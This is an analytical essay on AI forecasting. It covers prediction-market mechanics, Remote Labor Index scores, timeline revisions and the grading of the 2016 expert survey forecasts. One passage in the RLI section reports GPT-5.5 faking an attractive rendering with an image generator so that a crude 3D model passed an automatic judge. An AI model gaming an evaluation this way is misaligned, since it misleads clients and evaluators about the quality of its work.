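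A few people can decide Metaculus' community prediction on a question with few forecasters, because recent forecasts get more weight. Metaculus' published formula takes each person's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. The community prediction is the value that splits the total weight in half. With 20 forecasters, the newest forecast has about 13% of the weight and the five newest have 54%, so if those five people agree, they set the community prediction by themselves. This is reasonable if the other 15 made their forecasts before some important news, but less so if the five are newcomers who all read the same article.

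A market price can depend on even fewer people. Take a market in which an automated market maker uses the logarithmic market scoring rule. If it has sold y Yes shares and n No shares, its price for a Yes share is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Whoever funds the market chooses b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. Raising the price from p₀ to p₁ costs a trader

b × ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)).

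Suppose a Yes share pays 1 unit of the market's currency, the price is 0.11, and a trader thinks the true chance is 20%. She buys until the price reaches 0.20, because beyond that each share would cost more than she thinks it is worth. If b is 100, she pays 10.7 units for about 70 shares, which by her own estimate are worth 14.1. The next visitor sees a 20% chance and can't tell that one person moved the price there for less than 11 units. If b were 10,000, the same move would cost her 1,066 units, and she would probably consider it more carefully.

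Manifold uses play money called mana, and new users get 1,000 mana for free. Its prices still have some value as forecasts, because people who trade well build up mana and gain more influence over prices, and many of them care about their record. But traders don't risk their savings, so they have one less reason to research carefully.

Metaculus forecasters have no money tied up in distant questions, but they have to wait for their scores. Someone who worked hard in 2024 on a question about 2030 will wait more than five years for her score, and she could have spent that effort on questions that resolved within a month.

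### What the Remote Labor Index measures

Two of the Manifold markets concern the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark of freelance jobs built by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers from Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding many, they had 240. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the largest took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

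Each project includes a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the version the professional produced. In one, the agent has to redesign a client's engagement ring around a differently cut stone and supply a 3D model and realistic images. In another, it gets a recorded voice-over and has to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

The agent works alone from the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good. This standard is demanding because the agent has to match someone the client was content to pay, so a rough but usable draft doesn't count. Evaluators agree with each other about 94% of the time.

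In another way, the test is easier than real client work. The professional who did the job also supplied the brief, and the team checked that it contained enough information to finish the job, whereas real clients leave things out. Nobody answers the agent's questions during an RLI project, but a capable agent shouldn't need to ask any.

The team also left out work that involves dealing with people, physical work, and work whose results take months to show, such as improving a site's search ranking. It excluded back-end development because evaluators can't easily check it in a web browser. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The payment site from the AI Impacts survey would probably not have qualified, since much of the job is back-end work.

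### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column converts the published percentages into whole projects.

At first, agents mostly failed in basic ways. According to Scale Labs' official leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, evaluators found amateurish quality in 46% of the failed projects and incomplete work in 36%, and some projects failed for more than one reason. Agents also submitted corrupt or empty files, and drawings of houses that changed shape from one drawing to the next. The few successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and looking up data.

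Claude Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%, the figure given in *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, according to the Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026). If the agent had failed all 22 remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The final score of 15.8% matches three successes among the 22.

The jump in July came partly from better testing conditions. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety later raised the limit to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose developer charged more for it, according to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Each agent also got up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip if the job needed one, and a virtual desktop with over 30 professional programs. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back until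 it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects these changes as well as progress in the models.

The scores also arrive slowly, because people have to produce them. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it agreed with the human evaluators on older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators had found 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. An evaluator who opened the 3D file would notice the mismatch at once, but the automatic judge couldn't operate the software reliably enough to check.

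Anthropic announced its latest models on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the RLI, according to a comparison table on Anthropic's product page (*Claude Fable 5.2*). The next best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, score about 21%, and Fable 5.2's predecessor scores 17.9%. If Anthropic had waited until January 2027 to release Fable 5.2, the best score for 2026 would have been about 21%, unless another model had scored higher.

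### What traders expected of the index

Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* has nine possible answers for the highest score by the end of 2026. On 7 February 2026, when 20 people had traded about 18,000 mana on it, the prices were as follows.

| Best score by 31 December 2026 | Price |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 6% |
| 10–20% | 20% |
| 20–30% | 24% |
| 30–40% | 18% |
| 40–50% | 11% |
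| 50–60% | 7% |
| 60–70% | 6% |
| 70–80% | 5% |
| 80% or more | 4% |

The best published score was then below 5% and the traders' median forecast was about 30%, so they already expected at least a sevenfold rise in eleven months. They gave only an 11% chance to the range containing 41.3%, the same as an equal split across the nine answers. But they gave about a one-in-three chance to a score of 40% or more, so they were not far wrong. In July, when the record was 15.8%, the same median would have looked too high.

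The market hasn't resolved yet, and Anthropic's table doesn't settle it because the rules call for an official release from Scale AI or the Center for AI Safety. The rules also limit what an agent may spend, using AI Digest's procedure of adding up the prices of the cheapest projects. RLI projects have a median price of $200 and a mean of $633. If the prices are log-normally distributed, as such prices often are, an agent that completes 41.3% of the projects may spend about $110 on each, while one that completes 15.8% may spend only about $40. In July, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, not counting graphics chips, so it might have exceeded the limit if a typical run came anywhere near that cap. The limit is easier for Fable 5.2 to meet because it completed more projects and Anthropic charges less for it than for its predecessor.

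A second Manifold market is about the year in which the automation rate will reach 80%. On 25 March 2026, its traders gave 65% to 2027, 19% to 2028, 9% to 2026, and almost no chance to 2030 or later. This confident forecast came from only seven traders, with a total volume of 290 mana. Manifold gives new users more than three times that amount for free, so a single new user could have outspent all seven combined.

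The traders also still gave 2025 a 2% chance, almost three months after that year had ended with the record nowhere near 80%. Betting against 2025 carried practically no risk, but the profit would have been about 2 mana for every 98 staked, possibly after a wait of years, and evidently nobody thought that worthwhile. The chance of reaching 80% by the end of 2026 also differed between the two markets. It was 11% in this one, counting the 2% on 2025, and had been 4% six weeks earlier in the market with 20 traders.

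Even so, 2027 is a plausible answer. The record has doubled about every three months since the launch. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports the same pace in *The Looming Labor Cliff* but warns against projecting it forward. Another one and a half doublings would take the score past 100%, so a straight extrapolation is wrong. The ratio of successes to failures is better for extending the trend because it has no upper limit. It rose from about 0.026 in October 2025 to 0.70 in November 2026. At the same pace, it would reach 4, which corresponds to a score of 80%, around the middle of 2027.

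This could easily be too early. Some of the past gains came from bigger budgets and better software around the models, and the organisers can't repeat those improvements indefinitely. Some of the remaining projects may also be especially hard for agents. The Center for AI Safety mentions transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, which skilled people do quickly but agents in July could not do at all.

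Those examples also show why LEAP's forecasts of time horizons can't be converted into forecasts of RLI scores. On the RLI, unlike on METR's software tasks, the success rate stays flat or rises slightly as the time a professional needed increases. So a forecaster who knows that agents will soon handle eight-hour coding tasks can infer little about which freelance projects they will complete.

### Would 80% mean that AI can do remote jobs?

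*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the RLI and two similar benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to go along with more useful AI. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, and that even a high score wouldn't imply that AI could take over a whole profession. Somebody with a remote job also has to work out what needs doing, find the right file among thousands, and remember what a colleague said last month.

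Epoch AI tried a test closer to this, using its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for human work. The models had to gather their own context and use the same tools as the staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a later round, in which none of the six models tested, including Fable 5.2, reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

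Epoch's 65% and the RLI's 41.3% measure different things, because a report that meets two-thirds of its requirements earns two-thirds of the marks from Epoch but would usually earn nothing on the RLI. Epoch's tasks also cover only one office. Still, its result is a good reason not to read an RLI score as the percentage of remote jobs AI can do.

### Whether people will hand the work over

Some questions about remote work depend on adoption. In September 2025, a Manifold market with 19 traders, *Will AI automate all remote jobs*, gave a 6% chance that this would happen by 1 January 2027, excluding jobs that legally require a person. To resolve yes, the market requires that AI systems have fully automated all other remote jobs, that companies have deployed the systems at scale, and that none of these jobs needs a human worker for any part of it.

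One commenter asked how the market would resolve if AI could do all the jobs but hadn't yet replaced everyone, since companies might still be setting up the systems or some customers might refuse to deal with them. As written, the rules seem to require actual deployment, so the market would resolve No. The market is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do, because one translation agency with a human proofreader would be enough to make it resolve No.

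The market will almost certainly resolve No within weeks. The 6% was probably too high even in 2025, but a trader who was sure of that would have had to tie up 94 mana for about 15 months to win 6.

Metaculus users forecast a milder kind of adoption in Metaculus' *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024). The latest estimate, from 20 forecasters, was that 84% of U.S. remote workers will hand such tasks to AI at least three times a week in 2030.

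A worker could have an agent write three reports a week, throw one away, rewrite half of another, and still count towards the 84%. It is also unclear from the title whether the hour is the agent's working time or a person's.

Metaculus opened the question on 30 October 2024 and closed it on 21 November, so nobody has been able to revise a forecast since. The page also lists the resolution date as 31 December 2029, even though the year the question covers begins the next day.

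The two forecasts would be incompatible if AI automated all remote jobs, because there would be hardly any remote workers left to delegate anything. Forecasters who expect 84% of remote workers to be using AI in this way are picturing agents that work for people who still have jobs.

### A million dollars from an online shop

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a new kind of Turing test in *MIT Technology Review*. He wanted to test what AI can get done in the world, rather than whether it can pass for a person in conversation, as in the original test Alan Turing described in 1950. He suggested giving an AI system $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The system would have to spot what people want to buy, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate a contract and run the marketing. People would handle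 a few legal steps, such as opening a bank account.

The Metaculus user Spirit59 turned this into a forecasting question, *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million …”*, with a deadline of 1 January 2030. In autumn 2024, the community prediction was 13%, from 57 forecasters. That was a year before the RLI existed and about two years before any agent could complete 40% of its projects, so the 13% shouldn't be quoted as a current estimate.

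The test requires much more than running a shop. Very few human shopkeepers multiply their money by ten in a few months. An agent that ran a small shop unaided at a steady profit for a year would fail the test, even though that would be a remarkable achievement. The instruction also doesn't make clear whether the $1 million means profit or sales. A shop with a 10% profit margin would need $10 million in sales to make $1 million in profit.

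On the other hand, one success anywhere in the world would be enough. Suppose that an agent has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting on a product that sells wildly. If 1,000 people each give an agent $100,000 and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The winner would look like a brilliant merchant, and the other 999 would have little reason to publish their losses. Forecasters therefore have to estimate how many people will try, as well as how good the agents will be. They also have to consider whether a winner would tell anyone, since someone whose agent found such a profitable method might prefer to keep it secret.

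In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran a much more modest trial in which a Claude model managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Customers talked it into giving discounts. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and it finished with less money than it started with.

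The model in that trial is now several generations old, so its losses are weak evidence about what agents can do at the end of 2026. The kinds of mistake it made still matter, because the RLI doesn't test for them. No customer haggles with the agent during an RLI project, and a bad decision on one project doesn't leave it with less money for the next. An agent could get much better at freelance design work and still be easily talked into bad deals when running a shop.

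Alongside the $1 million question, Metaculus displayed one on when an AI chief executive would openly run a company above various market values, and the date shown was 9 January 2082. LEAP's experts gave a much earlier date for tiny companies worth $10 billion, but the two forecasts are compatible because a founder with thousands of agents would still be the chief executive. A board that wanted to appoint an AI instead would have to persuade its shareholders, its bank and probably a court that someone was still responsible.

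## How estimates moved after 2023

Most of the forecasts that can be compared over time have shifted to earlier dates since 2023, though one group's shifted later during 2025 and then back. Such comparisons are limited to the few questions about AI that forecasters have answered more than once in the same words. AI Impacts' respondents dated high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to 2047 and the LEAP panel dated artificial general intelligence (AGI) to 2050, but these dates can't be used to measure a trend because different people were answering different questions.

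### Calendar dates and years to go

A median forecast can change in its date or in the number of years remaining, and the two are easy to confuse. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) gives AI Impacts' preliminary figures from that year. Researchers' 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. The wait fell by eight years, from 45 to 37, but six of those years had passed between the surveys, and the expected date moved by only two.

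A forecaster's median date can also move later without any change in her beliefs. Suppose she thinks that each year brings a 6.7% chance that an AI agent will run a business unaided for the first time. The chance of ten years passing without it is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so in January 2024 her median date is the end of 2033. Two years later, no agent has done it and she still believes in the 6.7%. Her median is still ten years away, so it has moved to the end of 2035. A chart of her median dates would suggest that she had become more pessimistic.

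Forecasts normally move somewhat later as time passes without the milestone arriving. The made-up forecaster from the first section gave the payment site a 25% chance of being feasible by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2028 and 75% by the end of 2033. If the site still isn't feasible at the end of 2026, she has to spread the first 25% over later dates, in proportion to the chances she already gave them. Her new median is the date by which she originally gave 62.5%, which is about mid-2031. If her median is still 2028 then, something must have made her more optimistic. The effect is much smaller for a milestone expected decades away, because the forecaster gave it little chance of arriving so soon.

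### The 2024 survey of AI researchers

In October 2025, AI Impacts had not yet published the results of its 2024 survey. It has since released them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought". The estimates given earlier for payment sites, security flaws and machine-learning papers date from October 2023, so they are no longer the newest in this series.

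The 2024 survey is fairly easy to compare with the previous one because AI Impacts kept its questions almost identical, but the number of respondents fell from 2,778 to 1,580. If each person again saw four of the 39 tasks, each task received about 140 estimates instead of 250, which makes the margin of error about a third wider. Between 2022 and 2023, the estimate for the average task moved by only one year, and a shift of that size on a single task could easily be chance. A shift in the same direction across most of the tasks would be better evidence of a real change.

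Each round also has a new sample, although many researchers publish at the same venues every year and some probably answered in both 2023 and 2024. Comparing only those people's answers would remove the effect of the changing sample for the broad questions. This would work badly for the agent tasks, because someone asked about the payment site in 2023 would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of being asked about it again in 2024.

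### Metaculus and the first general AI system

On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. The expected wait fell from 16 years to 6, and two years of that drop are the time that passed between the forecasts.

The question requires a single system to do four things. It must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to identify it as a machine and can send images and audio as well as text. It must assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, given suitable robot hardware and written instructions. It must average 90% on a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of academic subjects, with at least 75% in each. And it must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

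None of the four conditions in the Metaculus question is a whole job. An agent could build payment sites, patch software and do a company's accounts without help, and the question would stay open until a robot had assembled the model car. A system could meet all four conditions and still run a shop badly. The eight-year shift is therefore good evidence that Metaculus users became more optimistic about AI in general, but only indirect evidence about agents.

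The question's wording stayed the same, but people joined and left, so it is also unclear how many users became more optimistic. Metaculus could check by following only the users who forecast in both years.

### The same panellists nine months apart

In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (the technology of a decade), electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10.

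Panellists spread their probability over the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute worked out each person's average.

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The typical expert's change was modest, since a panellist who moves ten percentage points of probability from "like credit cards" to "like agriculture" raises her average by 0.20. The change is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose level 8, the technology of the century, rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice had moved from the technology of the decade to the technology of the century by spring 2026.

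Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) fell by more than one. If large moves were equally likely in either direction, at least 40 of these 69 people would rise about one time in nine, so the large moves alone are weak evidence of a trend. Everyone had the same nine months of AI news between answers, and some people probably just answered a hard question differently the second time.

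The averages are stronger evidence. If the individual changes roughly follow a bell curve and 26% of them are larger than one level, their standard deviation is about 0.9. The panel has 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 are experts. In a group of that size, chance would move the average by no more than about 0.12 in either direction 95% of the time. The experts' rise of 0.20 is outside that range, as is the superforecasters' rise of 0.39 outside the wider range for their smaller group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that repeated panels may help separate real changes of view from noise, as this one seems to have done.

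The passage of time can't explain the rise either, because the target year stayed at 2040. AI had nine months less to have its impact, which should have lowered the forecasts slightly.

But panellists may have influenced one another. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 after the institute had published both groups' first answers. In a Delphi study, organisers show participants the group's anonymous answers between rounds so that they will reconsider their own. Superforecasters who read LEAP's published results could have reconsidered in the same way, although LEAP isn't a Delphi study.

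### Forecasters who moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

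Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The group compared the numerical predictions in *AI 2027* with events and found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

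The dates then moved earlier again. The table uses two of the group's milestones. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
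|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The spring dates for Kokotajlo come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates. Comparing Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date for the coder with his August forecast for the researcher, a different milestone, could wrongly suggest that he had moved later over the summer.

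In spring, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. If the horizon kept doubling at a steady rate, Kokotajlo's new estimate would move his late 2029 forecast about a year earlier, which is most of the change. The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, so this is only a rough check. The group's reasons for the cut include newly tested models and a new version of METR's test, which showed a faster trend than the old one. Part of the shift therefore came from better measurement rather than new progress in AI.

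The November revision was larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, counting 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a figure that high by November below 4%. Everyone on the team now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

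New evidence clearly changed this forecast, but the change depends heavily on one estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The same calculation converts that range to an AI contribution of between 1.2 and 2.4, and at the low end the August forecast would have needed much less correction. The group's different methods put the milestone anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Their agreement with one another adds little evidence because they share a model and read the same METR report.

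### What moved the medians

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded to news articles that had misread their revisions. To reduce confusion, the AI Futures Project's online model now opens with Kokotajlo's settings instead of Lifland's. The two men's dates for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart at the time, so a visitor who looked before and after the switch could have concluded that the group had moved its forecast sharply earlier, even though neither man had changed his.

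Changes in who responds are a larger problem for surveys with open entry. Respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for HLMI, which the AI Futures Project defines there as AI being better than people at every cognitive task. That definition leaves out physical work, so the 2030 median isn't comparable with AI Impacts' 2047. In January 2026, AI Digest opened a new survey to anyone. A different median in the new survey would show that people had changed their views only if AI Digest compared the answers of those who took both. Forecasters with HLMI medians up to 2030 were about as accurate in the 2025 survey as those with later medians, so their accuracy can't be used to decide whose HLMI dates to trust.

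New evidence probably explains much of the movement in LEAP and at the AI Futures Project. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, almost everyone underestimated progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. Superforecasters then raised their LEAP forecasts about twice as much as experts did, as we would expect of people who had been more surprised. Kokotajlo and Lifland had started from a much faster scenario, so the events of 2025 led them to expect slower progress. This explanation fits the public less well, since its forecasts hardly moved. Most people may not follow AI closely enough to notice that they were wrong.

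Panellists may have changed how they interpret the question, and this is the hardest cause to rule out. In 2025, a panellist might have interpreted "comparable to electricity" as a claim about economic growth, and a year later as a claim about how often people use AI. Her answer would rise even if she expected the same future, and she might not notice that she was interpreting the question differently.

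| Series | Same people | Same wording | Reasons published |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | No | Almost | No |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Only some | Yes | Only in users' comments |
| LEAP, impact by 2040 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder | Yes | Yes, during 2026 | Yes, in detail |

Looking at years to go as well as dates corrects for the passage of time. Only LEAP and the AI Futures Project can rule out a change of respondents. The AI Futures Project gives the fullest account of why its dates moved, but it represents a handful of people who already expected fast progress. LEAP covers a much wider range of opinion, and its panellists' written reasons may show when someone has started to read a question differently. But its repeated question is about AI's impact on society. To track changes in the expected dates of agent milestones, LEAP would have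 to ask the same panellists again about something like METR's eight-hour tasks.

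## How milestone forecasts are scored, and the record of the 2016 items

Forecast dates can move earlier for years without becoming more accurate. Checking accuracy requires forecasts old enough to compare with events, and the best source is the list of 32 tasks in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. When Grace and colleagues published it, they noted that respondents expected AI to do many of the tasks within a decade, so the list would eventually show how reliable the experts were. Two writers graded the forecasts in 2023.

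### From a date to a score

To score a forecast of a date, someone first picks a cutoff. They read off the probability that the forecaster gave to the milestone by then, and code the outcome as 1 if the milestone had been met and 0 if it hadn't. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the two:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of milestones, pᵢ is the forecast probability for milestone i, and oᵢ is its outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, because each forecast differs from the outcome by 0.5.

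AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median respondent's estimates of how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The table below scores the forecasts for three of the tasks 5.5 years after the survey, using linear interpolation between those points.

| Task | Years to 10%, 50%, 90% | Chance by 5.5 years | Outcome | Squared gap |
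|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 90% | Met | 0.01 |
| Write simple Python code | 3, 10, 20 | 24.3% | Met | 0.57 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2, 4, 6 | 80% | Not met | 0.64 |

For the Python task, 5.5 years is 2.5 years into the seven-year stretch between the 10% and 50% points, so the forecast is 10% + 40% × 2.5/7. The three squared gaps average 0.41, much worse than 0.25, even though the poker forecast was almost perfect. The Angry Birds forecast raised the average most because the respondents were confident and wrong.

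The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, like those used to award LEAP's prizes. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and reports 80% expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she reports 100% or 60% instead, she expects a worse score of 0.20.

### Scoring the whole curve

A single cutoff treats near misses harshly. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, give the example of an event that a forecaster thinks will probably happen by 7 July, but that happens on 14 July. Her score is as bad as if it had never happened. The remedy is to score her probability for every date at once. One such measure, the continuous ranked probability score, is

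S = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

where F(t) is the chance she gave to the milestone by time t, and H(t) is 0 until the milestone arrives and 1 afterwards. The result is in years, and lower is better. Suppose Ana spreads her probability evenly over the next ten years, while Ben puts all of his evenly between years four and six. If the milestone arrives after five years, Ana scores 0.83 and Ben 0.17. If it arrives after nine, Ana scores 2.43 and Ben 3.67. The score therefore rewards a narrow forecast that is right and punishes one that is wrong, but a delay of one week can never change it by more than a week.

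### The 2016 tasks, as judged in 2023

In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, Patrick Levermore graded all 32 tasks for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. AI Impacts had called a task feasible if a leading lab could get it working within a year, so he took a public success by February 2023 as a sign that the task had been feasible a year earlier, and set his cutoff at 5.5 years after the survey.

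He used only the respondents who had given years for fixed probabilities and rounded their median forecasts down to the nearest of the three probabilities. If a task had a 10% chance by year 3 and 50% by year 10, he treated the forecast for year 5.5 as 10%. He also raised anything below 10% to 10%.

| Forecast after rounding | Met | Not met |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Poker | None |
| 50% | Grouping new kinds of image; sorting long lists; simple factual questions | StarCraft 2; Angry Birds; half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play; folding laundry |
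| 10% | Video from a new angle; transcribing speech; simple Python; open-ended factual questions; questions with no settled answer; explaining game moves | Three translation tasks; phone banking; recognising an object seen once; reading aloud; publishable theorems; the Putnam mathematics contest; Go with a human amount of practice; a random new game; all Atari games; a 5 km race; LEGO; a history essay; a hit song; a fake Taylor Swift song; a bestseller; physical laws of a virtual world |

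Nineteen of the forecasts cost 0.01 each, seven cost 0.25 and six cost 0.81. The total is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21.

Levermore first published an overall score of 0.19, then changed two verdicts two days later. He decided that AI had not met the StarCraft task but had met the task of explaining a machine's moves in a game, so the number of tasks met stayed at ten. The StarCraft change did not affect the overall score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the task is met. The overall score rose only because the score for the game-moves task went from 0.01 to 0.81.

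Levermore concludes that the experts did "a fairly good job", but 0.25 is an easy score to beat when only ten of 32 tasks have been met. He estimates that the experts expected about nine to be met. Someone who knew only that total and gave every task the same 28% chance would have scored 0.216. The experts' views about which tasks would come first improved on that score by less than 0.01.

The experts' forecasts had some value. When Levermore randomly reassigned them among the tasks, the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. That shuffle was unlucky, but the average over all possible shuffles, about 0.27, is still worse than the actual score. He also shifted the forecast dates. The score was 0.26 if the experts had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to come 1.5 times sooner. Applying his rounding rule to the shifted dates improves these scores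 to about 0.24 and 0.25. The experts' actual dates score best in either version, but with 32 tasks the margin is weak evidence.

Levermore thinks his rounding unfairly made the experts' score 5–10% worse. But drawing straight lines between the points instead, as in the three-task table, gives 0.22, which is no better. This method improves the experts' score on tasks such as Python and worsens it on tasks such as Angry Birds, and the two effects roughly cancel.

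He also cautions that labs may have met more of the milestones in private, that his verdicts were partly subjective, and that he wrote the piece quickly as a blog post. He found no evidence on whether people who forecast well a few years ahead also do so over decades. Another weakness is the small number of forecasters. Only 24 people answered the StarCraft question in either format, so the median he scored came from about a dozen of them.

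### Errors that cancelled out

The expected total of nine is close to the ten tasks met because large errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The next table groups the tasks by subject and adds up the chances from the straight-line method for each group.

| Group | Tasks | Expected by the cutoff | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, answering questions, explaining, coding | 7 | 1.7 | 5 |
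| Images and speech | 5 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Everything else | 10 | 2.0 | 1 |

This fits Levermore's impression that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Agents that build websites or patch software rely mainly on the skills in the first row, where the researchers' forecasts were much too late, so their overall score of 0.21 is a poor guide to how well the same field forecasts progress on agents.

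The other half of the 2016 respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, and their ten-year forecasts came due in May and June 2026. Their median probabilities imply that about 13 of the 32 tasks would be met by then. Levermore had already found ten met by February 2023, and later said that GPT-4 seemed to meet an eleventh, the history essay. AI has advanced so much since then that the final count is almost certainly above 13, which would mean that this group, too, underestimated the pace of progress overall. Some forecasts will be heavily penalized. For example, the respondents gave AI a 5% chance of matching the best Putnam contestants within ten years, and the penalty for a 5% forecast is 0.90 if the milestone is met. It probably was, since an AI system had scored 94% on the much harder FrontierMath problems by September 2026.

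### Dating things that had already happened

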